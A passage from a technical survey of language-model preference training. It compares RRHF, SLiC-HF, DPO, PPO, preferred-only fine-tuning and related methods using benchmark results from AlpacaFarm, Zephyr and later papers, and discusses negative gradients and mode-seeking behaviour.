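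Yuan and colleagues tested RRHF on Anthropic's dialogue dataset with Alpaca, a seven-billion-parameter LLaMA model fine-tuned to follow instructions. They generated four new responses to each prompt, added the two from the dataset and ranked all six with a reward model. Because they did this before training, they needed only one model in memory during training. Their code was about 30 lines longer than the code for SFT.

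| Method, starting from Alpaca | Average reward (higher is better) |
|---|---|
| No further training | −1.18 |
| SFT on the best response, without the ranking term | −1.14 |
| PPO | −1.03 |
| RRHF, responses from beam search | −1.03 |
| RRHF, responses from random sampling | −0.96 |
| Best-of-4 sampling | −0.97 |

Beam search looks for high-probability text instead of drawing tokens at random. When the responses come from beam search, the ranking term accounts for nearly three-quarters of RRHF's gain. Human judges preferred RRHF in 27 comparisons and PPO in 25, and rated 48 as ties. The PPO runs used a software library's settings for a different model, so better tuning might have changed the result.

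RRHF depended heavily on the quality of its training responses. The trained model's average reward was usually close to that of the best training response to each prompt, so Yuan and colleagues called RRHF a best-of-n learner. When they trained Alpaca on only the dataset's preference pairs, its score from the reward model fell to −1.31, below where it had started.

Drawing new responses from the current model during training caused the opposite problem. The reward quickly rose to 0.34, but perplexity reached 63.8, compared with about 14 for the other Alpaca versions, and the model wrote friendly but meaningless thanks. The ranking loss limits how far any one pair can push the model, but new pairs keep adding to the push. A KL penalty lowered perplexity to 19.8 and the reward to −0.86, which was still better than PPO's. However, the penalty requires a reference model, which RRHF was meant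 to avoid.

The trained language model also became a rough reward model, an early version of an idea central to DPO. Yuan and colleagues used its scores to guess which of two responses people had preferred. The guesses were right 61.8% of the time, compared with 45.1% for the original Alpaca and 68.5% for the reward model.

### SLiC-HF adds a margin

Zhao, Joshi and colleagues (2023), in *SLiC-HF*, adapted a method called sequence likelihood calibration, which had originally ranked a model's outputs by their similarity to a human-written text. The new version ranks them by human preference:

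loss = max(0, δ − log model(chosen | x) + log model(rejected | x)) − λ × log model(target | x)

The first part is a hinge loss. It falls linearly as the chosen response's log-probability rises relative to the rejected one's, and stays at zero once the gap reaches δ. Zhao and colleagues set δ to 1, so the loss stops widening the gap once the chosen response is e (about 2.7) times as likely as the rejected one. The second part is SFT on a target text, either a human-written answer or the best of the model's own samples. It keeps the model near its starting point without a frozen copy in memory.

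Without the SFT part, the optimum for the running example gives G a probability of 73.1%. This matches the optimum of the KL-penalized objective at β = 1, but only by coincidence. The hinge loss would give the same 73.1% whether people preferred G 55% or 99% of the time, because it depends on which response is better but not on how much better. It also doesn't account for how likely each response was under the reference model.

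There were two ways to get pairs. The direct variant used human-labelled pairs as they were. The sample-and-rank variant drew eight summaries from the SFT model and put them through a knockout tournament, in which a ranking model with 11 billion parameters chose each winner. Every match gave one training pair. Zhao and colleagues tested both on Reddit posts, using a T5 model with 770 million parameters and 64,000 human comparisons. The ranking model also judged the results:

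| Training | Win rate over human-written summaries | Average words |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | 45.0% | 23.6 |
| Preferred-only fine-tuning | 51.7% | 31.2 |
| SFT on the best of 8 samples | 65.4% | 28.3 |
| SLiC-HF, direct | 82.9% | 41.0 |
| SLiC-HF, sample and rank | 86.2% | 38.0 |

For someone who has only a file of preference pairs, the most informative comparison is between preferred-only fine-tuning and the direct variant of SLiC-HF. The direct variant, which keeps the rejected summaries in the loss, raised the win rate by 38 points, while preferred-only fine-tuning raised it by less than 7. Some of this may reflect longer summaries or the ranking model's errors, but human judges also preferred SLiC-HF. Choosing among four summaries of each of 100 posts, they picked SLiC-HF's 73% of the time, the human-written one 13%, and those from SFT and best-of-8 training 5% each.

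Zhao and colleagues compared SLiC-HF's summaries with PPO summaries that OpenAI had already produced using a six-billion-parameter model. Human judges preferred SLiC-HF's by 66% to 34%. When a reward model that scored one summary at a time replaced the ranking model, the margin was 56% to 44%, which was not statistically significant. The two SFT starting models had also scored 56% to 44% against each other, so this version of SLiC-HF seems to have gained about as much from preference training as PPO did. SLiC-HF's summaries were also a few words longer, and the two methods performed similarly after controlling for length.

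SLiC-HF therefore roughly matched PPO on this task while using about a quarter as much memory for model weights during training. Sampling was also easier to speed up because every sample came from the same SFT model, so many processors could generate samples at once, whereas PPO has to wait for each update before drawing the next batch.

### Why SLiC-HF did not catch on

SLiC-HF came out in May 2023, shortly before DPO, and already used a direct preference loss. In *Direct-Alignment Algorithms*, Lambert calls it the first modern algorithm of this kind but writes that it "did not catch on due to a combination of factors". He doesn't list the factors and warns that it is hard to explain why researchers adopt one method over another. Whether it was first is also disputable, since RRHF had appeared a month earlier and also compares responses inside the language model's loss.

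One likely factor is that the simplest version of SLiC-HF, the direct variant, was hard to control. Its summaries kept getting longer throughout training, so Zhao and colleagues had to use the ranking model to decide when to stop. They suspected the cause was that the human-labelled summaries, which came from other models, were too different from what their own model wrote. The sample-and-rank variant was stable, but it required training a ranking model and generating about 800,000 samples. DPO was appealing because it didn't need a ranking model or those extra samples.

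The missing reference model was another weakness. In a follow-up that shares most of its authors with SLiC-HF, Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Statistical Rejection Sampling Improves Preference Optimization*, trained T5 models with several losses on the same human-labelled pairs. Google's PaLM 2 compared the outputs with the texts used for SFT:

| Loss | Win rate, Reddit summaries | Win rate, Anthropic dialogue |
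|---|---|---|
| SLiC-HF's hinge loss | 60.5% | 15.7% |
| Hinge loss measured relative to the reference model | 66.6% | 22.9% |
| DPO | 67.7% | 24.0% |

DPO measures how far each response's probability has moved from its probability under the reference model. Adding this comparison to the hinge loss closed about 85% of the gap on both tasks. The choice between a hinge and DPO's smooth logistic curve mattered much less.

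But worse results can't be the whole explanation. With pairs from the sample-and-rank procedure, SLiC-HF's hinge loss reached 67.3% on summaries, which matched DPO trained on human-labelled pairs, and 30.7% on dialogue, which beat it. DPO's loss did even better on the same sampled pairs, at 69.0% and 39.6%, but few people choosing a method in mid-2023 could have known this.

DPO also had a clearer justification. Rafailov and colleagues derived its loss from the KL-penalized objective that PPO was meant to maximize, and included short code for it. Liu and colleagues, a group that included SLiC-HF's developers, admitted that SLiC and RRHF "lack theoretical understanding". SLiC-HF was also tested on only one summarization task, while the DPO paper covered film reviews, summaries and dialogue.

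Later tests gave people little reason to go back. Meng, Xia and Chen (2024), in *SimPO*, tuned each method separately and measured its win rate against GPT-4 Turbo, with a correction for the judge's preference for long answers:

| Method | Mistral 7B, base | Mistral 7B, instruct | Llama 3 8B, base | Llama 3 8B, instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 8.4% | 17.1% | 6.2% | 26.0% |
| SLiC-HF | 10.9% | 24.1% | 12.3% | 26.9% |
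| RRHF | 11.6% | 25.3% | 12.1% | 31.3% |
| DPO | 15.1% | 26.8% | 18.2% | 40.3% |

Both ranking losses improved on SFT in all four settings, and DPO generally beat both. With the Mistral instruct model, however, both ranking losses beat DPO on Arena-Hard, a set of difficult technical questions.

The hinge loss still has one advantage over DPO's loss, which keeps rewarding a wider gap however wide it already is. According to *SLIME* (2026), when one response always wins, DPO's implied reward can grow towards infinity and the KL constraint stops having any effect. DPO hasn't fully solved the problem of freed probability either. Lambert notes that it often makes both responses less likely, especially the rejected one, and may raise the probability of text that appears in neither.

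Some ideas from the two ranking losses outlasted the methods. *RePO* (2025) again used a loss built on the max(0, …) function. SimPO combined RRHF's division by length with a margin like SLiC-HF's, inside a logistic loss with no reference model. On the Mistral base model it reached 21.5%, compared with DPO's 15.1%. Without the margin it fell to 16.8%, and without the division by length it fell to 11.9% and wrote long, repetitive answers. Meng and colleagues explain that when the chosen response is longer, a loss based on total log-probability has to inflate the probability of long text to rank that response above the rejected one. SLiC-HF's loss also uses total log-probability, which may partly explain why its summaries kept getting longer.

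## How did the methods score in the same tests?

Most results so far come from papers that introduced one method and compared it with a few baselines. Their tasks, models and judges differ, so win rates from different papers are hard to compare. In May 2023, two Stanford groups released side-by-side tests of several methods. AlpacaFarm tested preferred-only training, conditional training, best-of-n distillation and PPO on general instructions, and later added DPO. The DPO paper compared DPO with preferred-only training, PPO and best-of-n sampling on film reviews, summaries and dialogue.

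### AlpacaFarm's design

Human labels are expensive, so Dubois and colleagues used language models to simulate the labellers. They fine-tuned LLaMA 7B on 10,000 instructions with example responses, and every method started from this SFT model. Binary FeedME, conditional training and DPO used only the 10,000 preference pairs built from the SFT model's responses. Expert iteration, Quark and PPO used a reward model trained on those pairs, plus another 20,000 instructions for which the language model wrote new responses.

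Thirteen simulated annotators labelled the pairs. Each was GPT-4, ChatGPT or text-davinci-003 with its own prompt. As a group, they agreed with the majority vote of three people 65% of the time, compared with 66% for a fourth person.

Dubois and colleagues made their simulation behave more like real feedback by flipping 25% of the training labels. With human labels, optimizing harder against the reward model eventually lowered the win rate, but this never happened when a single consistent GPT-4 prompt supplied the labels. Of the flip rates they tried, 25% was the lowest that reproduced this over-optimization.

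The test has 805 instructions from five public datasets, and a model's score is its win rate against text-davinci-003. The simulated annotators judged these comparisons without the random flips. To check the simulation, Dubois and colleagues also trained models with some of the methods on labels from crowdworkers and had crowdworkers judge the results.

### AlpacaFarm's scores

| Method | Win rate, simulated feedback | Win rate, human feedback |
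|---|---|---|
| PPO | 46.8% ± 1.8 | 55.1% ± 1.7 |
| DPO | 46.8% ± 1.7 | – |
| Best-of-1024 sampling | 45.0% ± 1.7 | 50.7% ± 1.8 |
| Expert iteration | 41.9% ± 1.7 | 45.7% ± 1.7 |
| SFT model (starting point) | 36.7% ± 1.7 | 44.3% ± 1.7 |
| Binary FeedME | 36.6% ± 1.7 | 37.9% ± 1.7 |
| Quark | 35.6% ± 1.7 | – |
| Conditional training | 32.4% ± 1.6 | – |

The margins match one standard error for 805 comparisons. If the errors are independent, two methods must differ by nearly 5 points for the gap to be significant at the 95% level. All the methods answered the same instructions, which may lower that threshold a little, but the margins don't include variation between training runs.

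By this standard, PPO clearly beat the SFT model, by 10.1 points in simulation and 10.8 with human feedback. Best-of-1024 sampling also clearly beat SFT, and it trailed PPO by a margin within the noise in both columns. SFT accounted for most of the improvement over the untuned LLaMA, which won only 11.3% of comparisons in simulation and 6.5% with human judges.

Preferred-only training didn't improve the model. Binary FeedME finished 0.1 points below its starting point in simulation and a significant 6.4 points below it with human feedback. With unlimited data, training would reach its target distribution, and the same labellers should like that model at least as much as the original. Something must therefore have gone wrong in training on a finite dataset.

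Conditional training lost 4.3 points, which is more than the printed margins but just short of significance, so the safer conclusion is that it didn't help. Quark's score is weaker evidence about conditioning because this version trained only on the top-scoring bin, so the model never saw a poor response marked with its own token. Dubois and colleagues chose this version because it had done better in preliminary runs than training on all the bins.

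Expert iteration, the benchmark's form of best-of-n distillation, kept about three-fifths of the gain from best-of-n sampling in simulation and about a fifth with human feedback. The gain with human feedback was 1.4 points, which could be due to chance. Sampling the training responses took about four hours on eight processors, while PPO reached its best score in less than two hours on the same machine.

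From these results, Dubois and colleagues suggested that learning a separate reward model "may be an important ingredient". Every method that beat the SFT model had one except DPO, which tied with PPO without using the extra 20,000 instructions. DPO was added to the benchmark later, so the suggestion fits the original set of methods better than the final set. DPO does learn a reward in a sense, but stores it in the language model's own probabilities.

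The tie between DPO and PPO was measured only in simulation. When human judges evaluated the PPO model trained on simulated labels, it won 43% of comparisons against text-davinci-003, no better than the SFT model's 44%. The simulation is a more reliable guide to how methods rank than to how much people will like a particular model. PPO, best-of-n sampling, expert iteration and Binary FeedME ranked in the same order in the simulated and human columns, but nobody checked whether DPO would have kept its rank.

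Length accounts for some of the differences. Human annotators preferred the longer of two responses 62% of the time, and simulated annotators 64% of the time. Among models trained on human feedback, responses averaged 278 characters for SFT, 458 for expert iteration on the best of 16 samples, 565 for best-of-16 sampling and over 620 for PPO at its best. Their win rates rose in the same order. Binary FeedME was an exception, because its responses averaged 371 characters, a third longer than the SFT model's, but people liked them less.

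Tuning may have helped PPO as well. Dubois and colleagues chose different KL coefficients for simulated and human feedback, and stopped PPO early because it peaked after 40 to 80 of its 390 steps. The paper's appendix gives detailed settings for PPO, Quark and DPO but none for Binary FeedME or conditional training. Better settings might have prevented Binary FeedME's drop in score with human labels, but they could hardly have produced a gain like PPO's, because Binary FeedME's target distribution differs so little from the SFT model's.

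### The DPO paper's three experiments

Rafailov and colleagues began with a task where they knew the true reward. GPT-2-large completed film reviews from their first few words, and a sentiment classifier rewarded positive completions. The SFT model wrote four completions for each of 25,000 openings, and the classifier ranked them, which gave 150,000 preference pairs without label noise.

A method can usually get more reward by moving further from the reference model, so Rafailov and colleagues compared the rewards that methods reached at each KL divergence from it, instead of single scores. They made 22 training runs with different settings and measured reward and KL divergence every 100 steps. DPO reached the highest reward at every KL divergence, beating even a version of PPO that used the classifier itself as its reward model. DPO and PPO have the same optimum, so PPO scored lower here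 because it optimized less well. Preferred-only training has no β to vary, so its runs differed only in their random seeds.

The second experiment trained GPT-J, a six-billion-parameter model, to summarize Reddit posts. GPT-4 compared each trained model's summaries with human-written ones. With greedy decoding (a temperature of 0), DPO won about 61% of comparisons and PPO 57%. Preferred-only training did not significantly improve on the SFT model. PPO was also more sensitive to temperature than DPO, and at high temperatures its win rate could fall to that of the base GPT-J.

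GPT-4's verdict depended on how Rafailov and colleagues phrased the question. They compared three sets of summaries with PPO's best ones, using human volunteers and two GPT-4 prompts:

| Summaries compared with PPO at temperature 0 | Human judges | GPT-4, also asked for concision | GPT-4, asked only about important points |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, temperature 0.25 | 58% | 54% | 47% |
| SFT, temperature 0.25 | 43% | 32% | 27% |
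| PPO, temperature 1 | 17% | 12% | 13% |

With the simpler prompt, GPT-4 slightly favoured PPO over DPO. Rafailov and colleagues used the other prompt for their main results because its verdicts were closer to the volunteers'. The human result is a better guide, but it comes from only 272 judgments, so the 95% margin is about 6 points even if each judgment is independent. There is also reason for caution about the PPO baseline, because people chose the SFT summary over PPO's in 43% of 122 judgments, so PPO's lead over its own starting point wasn't statistically clear.

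Rafailov and colleagues then gave the summarization models news articles, which neither DPO nor PPO had trained on. At temperature 0, DPO beat the reference summaries 36% of the time and PPO 26%. This suggests that DPO hadn't simply fitted the Reddit data more closely.

In the dialogue experiment, DPO started from a Pythia-2.8B model fine-tuned on the chosen responses in Anthropic's dataset. This preferred-only model was also a baseline, so any improvement over it came from using the rejected responses as well. GPT-4 compared each method's outputs with the dataset's chosen responses. Among the methods that didn't require drawing many samples, only DPO improved on the chosen responses. It also matched or beat the best of 128 samples from the preferred-only model.

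The dialogue test provides little evidence about PPO. Rafailov and colleagues used a PPO model released by another group, and found no prompt or temperature at which it beat the untuned Pythia-2.8B. They instead treated best-of-128 sampling as a rough proxy for PPO. This proxy may underestimate PPO's performance, since PPO's human-feedback score in AlpacaFarm was 4.4 points higher than that of best-of-1024 sampling.

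Some of the chosen responses were also weak baselines. For example, the dataset's chosen answer to "what is 7 plus 2" was 11. The DPO model answered nine, then rambled about an invented method of arithmetic. GPT-4, which was judging the two answers, preferred 11 and called it accurate.

Rafailov and colleagues tested their own method, DPO, on models with at most six billion parameters. They hardly tuned its β, which makes its lead more credible, but they did not compare it with conditional training or best-of-n distillation. Later rankings of DPO and PPO have varied. In *MA-RLHF* (2024), DPO did not improve on PPO for Reddit summaries but beat it on Anthropic's dialogues, while *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (2024) found PPO ahead across a range of datasets.

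### Preferred-only training in later tests

*Zephyr* (2023) describes an early check by a different group, the developers of Hugging Face's chat model of the same name. They fine-tuned Mistral 7B on about 200,000 dialogues, then trained it further on UltraFeedback, a dataset in which GPT-4 scored four models' responses to each of 64,000 prompts. For this second stage, they tried preferred-only training on the top-scoring responses and DPO, each for one pass over the data. MT-Bench is a set of two-turn questions on which GPT-4 marks a model's answers out of 10. AlpacaEval, an offshoot of AlpacaFarm, also compares a model's answers to 805 questions with those of text-davinci-003.

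| Training | MT-Bench | AlpacaEval win rate |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | 6.64 | 85.7% ± 1.2 |
| SFT, then preferred-only | 6.19 | 78.5% ± 1.4 |
| SFT, then DPO | 7.00 | 86.1% ± 1.2 |
| DPO without SFT | 4.76 | 30.8% ± 1.6 |

*Zephyr* reports that the preferred-only step had no impact, but the AlpacaEval score fell by 7 points, almost four standard errors. After one pass of DPO, the gain on AlpacaEval is well within the noise. The released model, which had three passes, reached 90.6%. The last row shows that DPO didn't replace ordinary SFT in this recipe.

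Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025), in *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, repeated the comparison with a newer model, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. They removed the stronger models' responses from UltraFeedback, so that even the chosen responses came from models weaker than the one being trained. Preferred-only training lowered the model's average score on eight benchmarks from 63.9 to 56.1, while DPO on the same pairs raised it to 64.5.

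The first test put preferred-only training at a disadvantage, because imitating weaker models was bound to hurt. In a fairer second test, the chosen responses were the model's own, and the rejected ones came from a three-billion-parameter model in the same family. The original model scored 63.9. Preferred-only training lowered the score to 62.7, DPO raised it to 64.3, and DPO with the labels reversed lowered it to 63.2. DPO's gain was small, but whether the score rose or fell depended on the labels.

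Geng and colleagues found a much larger effect with a feature they could count, the number of bold headings in a response. A smaller Llama model originally averaged 5.9 headings, and 4.4 after SFT on responses with three. After DPO on pairs that preferred three headings to two, it averaged 81.1, making nearly every word a heading. The model had learned the direction of the preference, toward more headings, and went far beyond either example. Learning a direction can help DPO improve on its training data, but it can also make the model overshoot.

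SFT on the chosen responses did worse than DPO in the direct comparisons by Geng and colleagues and in *Zephyr*. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025), from the University of Sydney and Imperial College London, seems to point the other way. It found that the quality of the chosen responses largely determines how well DPO works, while the quality of the rejected ones may matter little. It also argues that an online version of DPO, which keeps collecting new responses during training, effectively reduces to SFT on the chosen responses. But the finding that better chosen responses improve DPO doesn't show that SFT on those responses would do as well.

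### Conditional training and distillation in later tests

Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024) ran a second test of conditional training in *KTO*, comparing it with DPO, SLiC and a simplified form of PPO. They trained seven models with 1.4 to 30 billion parameters on three public preference datasets. GPT-4 judged the models' responses against the ones that would have been SFT targets.

DPO and the simplified PPO matched or beat conditional training and SLiC at every size. The gap was statistically significant only at 13 billion parameters and above. At those sizes, only DPO and the simplified PPO reached a win rate of 50%. Up to 7 billion parameters, none of the methods gained much over SFT. AlpacaFarm found a 10-point gain for DPO and PPO at that size, but its SFT data was separate from its preference data. Ethayarajh and colleagues had already used some of the chosen responses for SFT,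 which they suggest left less to gain.

The results for their simplified PPO also help show how much a learned reward model matters. This version drew no new samples and gave every chosen response a reward of +1 and every rejected one −1. It still performed as well as DPO on every model except the largest, although it was sensitive to its settings.

Distillation has done better in later tests than it did in AlpacaFarm. Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues (2024), in *Back to Basics*, returned to the DPO paper's summarization and dialogue datasets with models of about seven billion parameters. They included RAFT's loop of sampling and fine-tuning on the winners. Their own candidate was RLOO, a reinforcement learning method that compares each sample's reward with the average reward of the other samples for the same prompt. GPT-4 judged the summaries against human-written ones and the dialogue against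 the dataset's chosen responses:

| Method | Reddit summaries, Pythia | Anthropic dialogue, Pythia | Anthropic dialogue, Llama |
|---|---|---|---|
| RLOO, 4 samples per prompt | 77.9% | 43.7% | 64.1% |
| RAFT, 4 samples per prompt | 73.2% | 42.1% | 63.3% |
| RAFT, 2 samples per prompt | 72.1% | 37.7% | 58.4% |
| DPO | 66.6% | 39.0% | 61.9% |
| PPO | 67.6% | 29.2% | 32.0% |

With four samples, RAFT beat DPO in all three columns. On 1,000 test prompts, its lead of 6.6 points on summaries is statistically significant, but its leads of 3.1 and 1.4 points on dialogue are not. Ahmadian and colleagues had no stake in either method, so this comparison is more neutral than most. RAFT's much larger lead over PPO is weaker evidence, because PPO training seems to have gone badly wrong for the Llama model on dialogue. That model's answers averaged only 16 tokens, compared with 62 for RAFT and 104 for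 DPO.

RAFT is vulnerable to errors in the reward model's scores. When Ahmadian and colleagues added strong random noise to the scores, RAFT's reward dropped much further than RLOO's. RAFT trains only on the top-scoring response, which a wrong ranking can replace, while RLOO uses all the responses.

The number of rounds may explain part of the difference from AlpacaFarm. Dubois and colleagues ran expert iteration for one round, so all its training responses came from the original SFT model. RAFT kept sampling from the model as it improved.

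## Why did the likelihood-only methods fall behind?

Preferred-only fine-tuning, conditional training and plain best-of-n distillation all work by raising the likelihood of selected text. There are four competing explanations for why they fell behind PPO and DPO. Their target distributions may be too close to the reference model. They may need a negative gradient to make bad responses less likely. Their training data may be stale, because an earlier version of the model wrote it. Finally, poor optimization may keep them from reaching a target that is good enough. The first two explanations have the most support. Fresh data helps in some settings and hurts in others, and poor optimization seems to be a bigger problem for PPO than for the simpler methods.

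### How much the target explains

When the preference pairs are sampled from the reference model and data is unlimited, preferred-only fine-tuning can at most double a response's probability, and its win rate over the reference model cannot exceed two-thirds. Zhang and Ranganath's test on the OpenAssistant dataset suggests that this limit matters in practice, since preferred-only fine-tuning achieved about the low win rate that its target distribution implies.

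But a narrow target doesn't explain all of the shortfall. In AlpacaFarm's test with human labels, preferred-only training produced a model worse than the one it started from, a drop that its target doesn't account for. Reward-weighted regression (RWR) has also often done worse than PPO and DPO, even though all three have the same target at a given β.

### Fresh samples and negative gradients

Tajwar, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data*, tried to find out which features of these methods matter. They sorted methods by whether each one uses on-policy sampling, sample reuse and a negative gradient. On-policy sampling means training on new responses from the current version of the model. Sample reuse means taking more than one gradient step on each of those responses.

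| Method | On-policy sampling | Sample reuse | Negative gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | yes | yes | yes |
| REINFORCE | yes | no | yes |
| DPO, IPO and variants | no | – | yes |
| Preferred-only fine-tuning | no | – | no |
| RWR or best-of-n distillation on fixed data | no | – | no |
| ReST, or RWR and best-of-n distillation with new samples | yes | yes | no |

Their first experiments used bandit problems, in which a model makes a choice and immediately receives a reward. The prompt was a single token and the response was ten tokens from a vocabulary of 100. The response's reward was the average of its tokens' rewards. The reference model favoured tokens numbered around 15. In one version of the problem, the reward peaked at token 20, which the reference model already wrote often. In the other, it peaked at token 70.

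By the paper's formulas, the reference model is about eight times as likely to produce token 20 as token 70. If the tokens are independent, it is about a billion times as likely to produce a response of ten 20s as one of ten 70s. When a perfect answer starts with a probability that low, doubling it has little effect.

Tajwar and colleagues trained a tiny model on fixed samples from the reference model. Best-of-n distillation (SFT on the best of ten responses) and RWR both produced worse policies than IPO, which compares pairs. Adding a term to best-of-n distillation that lowered the probability of the nine losing responses closed most of its gap with IPO. This term resembles the unlikelihood loss that produced gibberish in the DPO paper, but Tajwar and colleagues kept it stable by applying it only to responses whose probability was still above a threshold.

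This is direct evidence for the negative-gradient explanation, because the samples and the positive part of the loss stayed the same. But the extra term also moves the target further from the reference model, so the experiment doesn't fully separate the first two explanations.

The next experiments trained language models to write responses of a particular length:

- **Min Length** rewarded the shortest responses, which the reference model rarely wrote.
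- **Mode Length** rewarded responses close to 203, the reference model's typical length.
- **Skew Length** also rewarded short responses, but 95% of the responses in the preference data had been cut short, so the data no longer resembled the reference model's output.

DPO clearly beat both preferred-only fine-tuning and RWR on fixed data in Min Length and Skew Length. In Mode Length all three performed about equally. Tajwar and colleagues also compared fixed data with fresh samples:

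| Method | Fresh samples? | Negative gradient? | Bandit with unlikely peak: reward (higher is better) | Min Length: final length (lower is better) | Skew Length: final length (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO or IPO on fixed data | no | yes | 0.82 | 1.0 | 11.8 |
| RWR | yes | no | 0.88 | 65.5 | 15.8 |
| PPO | yes | yes | 0.92 | 20.5 | 15.8 |
| DPO or IPO on fresh samples | yes | yes | 0.92 | 1.0 | 0.0 |

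Fresh samples helped more than a negative gradient in the bandit problem, but a negative gradient helped much more in Min Length. DPO or IPO on fresh samples had the best score or tied for it in every column. It was also fast, taking 0.4 hours in Min Length, compared with 15.5 hours for RWR on the same kind of processor. Some of the smaller differences may be noise, since the 11.8 in Skew Length has a reported spread of 14.0.

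The length tasks also make methods that overshoot look better than they are, because an empty response earns the highest possible reward even though it would be useless as an answer. The results measure how quickly a method can make large changes in probability, which is only part of what preference training requires.

Tajwar and colleagues therefore repeated the comparison on realistic data. In one test, a 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia model wrote two responses to each AlpacaFarm prompt, and AlpacaFarm's reward model labelled the pairs. In the other, they trained a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model on UltraFeedback, where stronger models such as GPT-4 had written many of the responses, and a separate 13-billion-parameter reward model scored the results. In both tests, DPO raised the average reward over the reference model much more than preferred-only fine-tuning did. The paper plots these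 gains but doesn't give exact numbers.

Tuning probably doesn't explain the gap. Tajwar and colleagues tried four learning rates for preferred-only fine-tuning, which has no other important setting, and five learning rates and four values of β for DPO. A difference in optima might still explain it. They say all these methods have the same optimum, but preferred-only fine-tuning has a different one. RWR is a better comparison in principle, but they tried β between 0.1 and 20 for RWR and between 0.01 and 0.5 for DPO, so DPO's optimum may have been further from the reference model.

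Tajwar and colleagues' classification fits AlpacaFarm's ranking fairly well, since PPO and DPO tied for first and both have a negative gradient. They also write that Quark beat SFT on that benchmark, but Quark's published score was 1.1 points below SFT's.

### Mode-seeking and mode-covering

Tajwar and colleagues explain their results by how each kind of training moves probability. SFT on selected samples minimizes the forward KL divergence, which makes it mode-covering (a mode is a peak in a distribution), so it pushes up the probability of every good response. PPO minimizes the backward KL divergence, which makes it mode-seeking, so it can do well by concentrating probability on a few good responses.

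The usual argument for this distinction assumes a model too simple to match the target. Tajwar and colleagues show that it also matters for a model that could match the target perfectly, because developers usually stop training before it gets there. Suppose the model has a separate adjustable score for each response. Apart from a constant shared by all responses, one training step of size η changes a response's log-probability by

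forward KL: η × (target − current)

backward KL: η × current × [log(target / current) + KL(current ‖ target)]

Here "target" and "current" are the response's probabilities under the two distributions. Take a prompt with two equally good answers, one common and one rare, and a bad answer that the model gives most of the time. At η = 1, the formulas give these probabilities:

| | Good, common answer | Good, rare answer | Bad answer |
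|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 30% | 5% | 65% |
| Forward KL, 1 step | 46% | 10% | 44% |
| Backward KL, 1 step | 67% | 7% | 26% |
| Forward KL, 5 steps | 49% | 35% | 16% |
| Backward KL, 5 steps | 78% | 13% | 9% |
| Target | 49% | 49% | 2% |

After one step, the mode-seeking model gives a good answer 74% of the time and the mode-covering model 56%. The mode-seeking model does this by favouring the good answer it was already likely to give, and even after five steps it gives the other good answer only 13% of the time. It is therefore the better choice for someone who wants one good answer, but it offers less variety.

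The difference in speed is less convincing than the difference in pattern, because the two losses don't need the same step size. If we double the step for the forward KL, the bad answer's probability falls to 25% after one step, about the same as with the backward KL. Tuning each method separately could remove much of the speed advantage in a case this simple.

Mode-seeking also has a weakness. The backward update is proportional to the response's current probability, so it barely reinforces an excellent answer that the model almost never writes. PPO can still reach such an answer if the reward increases gradually toward it. In the bandit problem, for example, token 60 had a reward of 0.37 even though the peak was at token 70.

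Although DPO doesn't minimize the backward KL divergence, Tajwar and colleagues argue that it is mode-seeking in a looser sense, because the probability it takes from rejected responses goes mostly to whatever was already most likely under the model. They also prove that, with suitably chosen rejected responses, adding a negative gradient widens the gap between chosen and rejected responses at least as fast as training without one. But they prove only that such rejected responses exist, and a given dataset may not contain them.

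### Why rejected responses can become more likely

In *ORPO*, Hong, Lee and Thorne (2024) fine-tuned OPT-350M, a small open model, on only the chosen responses in Anthropic's dialogue dataset and tracked the log-probabilities of both the chosen and rejected responses. The two rose together, and some rejected responses ended up more likely than the chosen ones.

This happens because two answers to the same prompt have a lot in common. They usually share a topic, a tone, a format and most of their vocabulary. SFT on one answer teaches the model all of these things, and most of them also make the other answer more likely. For example, suppose a rejected response has 200 tokens. If training makes 180 ordinary tokens 5% more likely and the 20 that make the answer bad 20% less likely, the log-probability changes by

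180 × log(1.05) + 20 × log(0.8) = 8.8 − 4.5 = +4.3

The whole response is now about 75 times as likely, even though the model has learned to avoid the response's faults. The extra probability comes from other text, such as continuations that don't look like dialogue.

A model may have learned something about quality even if the log-probabilities of both the preferred and rejected responses rise. The gap between the two log-probabilities is more informative. In Tajwar and colleagues' tests, this gap stayed near zero with preferred-only fine-tuning but widened with DPO.

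The effect also depends on where the responses came from. If both came from the reference model, the average of their log-probabilities cannot rise on new samples, because no other model assigns a higher average log-probability to the reference model's output. Both log-probabilities can rise when the text comes from a different model, as in Anthropic's dataset and UltraFeedback, or when training repeats the same examples. Tajwar and colleagues also saw both rise on AlpacaFarm, where the reference model had supposedly written the responses. That could happen only if the samples didn't exactly follow the reference model's distribution or if the measurement included training examples.

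Hong and colleagues' own method, ORPO, adds a comparison to the SFT loss:

loss = SFT loss on the chosen response − λ × log σ(log [odds(chosen) / odds(rejected)])

In ORPO's odds-ratio term, the odds of a response are P / (1 − P), where P is the geometric mean of its token probabilities. With this term, the rejected responses became less likely during training, while the likelihood of the chosen ones rose about as much as without it. Hong and colleagues compared ORPO with SFT on the chosen responses alone, using three sizes of OPT model and two datasets. ORPO's answers scored higher under a reward model in 69% to 84% of comparisons. Human judges might have favored ORPO less strongly, but the gap is too large to dismiss.

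Training on a comparison helps because raising the likelihood of the chosen response and lowering that of the rejected one roughly cancel on the wording they share, so most of the update goes to the differences. But the chosen response doesn't always become more likely. In Tajwar and colleagues' AlpacaFarm run, DPO made both responses less likely. On UltraFeedback, it made the chosen response more likely and the rejected one less likely, perhaps because those responses differed more and the model was larger.

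### Learning from two weak responses

If the useful information is in the difference between two responses, a model should be able to learn from a pair in which both are poor. Geng and colleagues call this the delta learning hypothesis. They tested it by training Llama models with eight billion and three billion parameters on weaker models' responses from UltraFeedback. SFT harmed both models, while DPO helped both. The smaller model's average benchmark score fell from 57.8 to 54.0 with SFT and rose to 59.0 with DPO.

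In Geng and colleagues' experiment with bold headings, DPO made the model write far too many, and controls showed that this was not a general side effect of DPO. When they reversed the labels, the average fell from 5.9 headings to 1.1. When both responses had three headings, the average barely changed, at 6.1.

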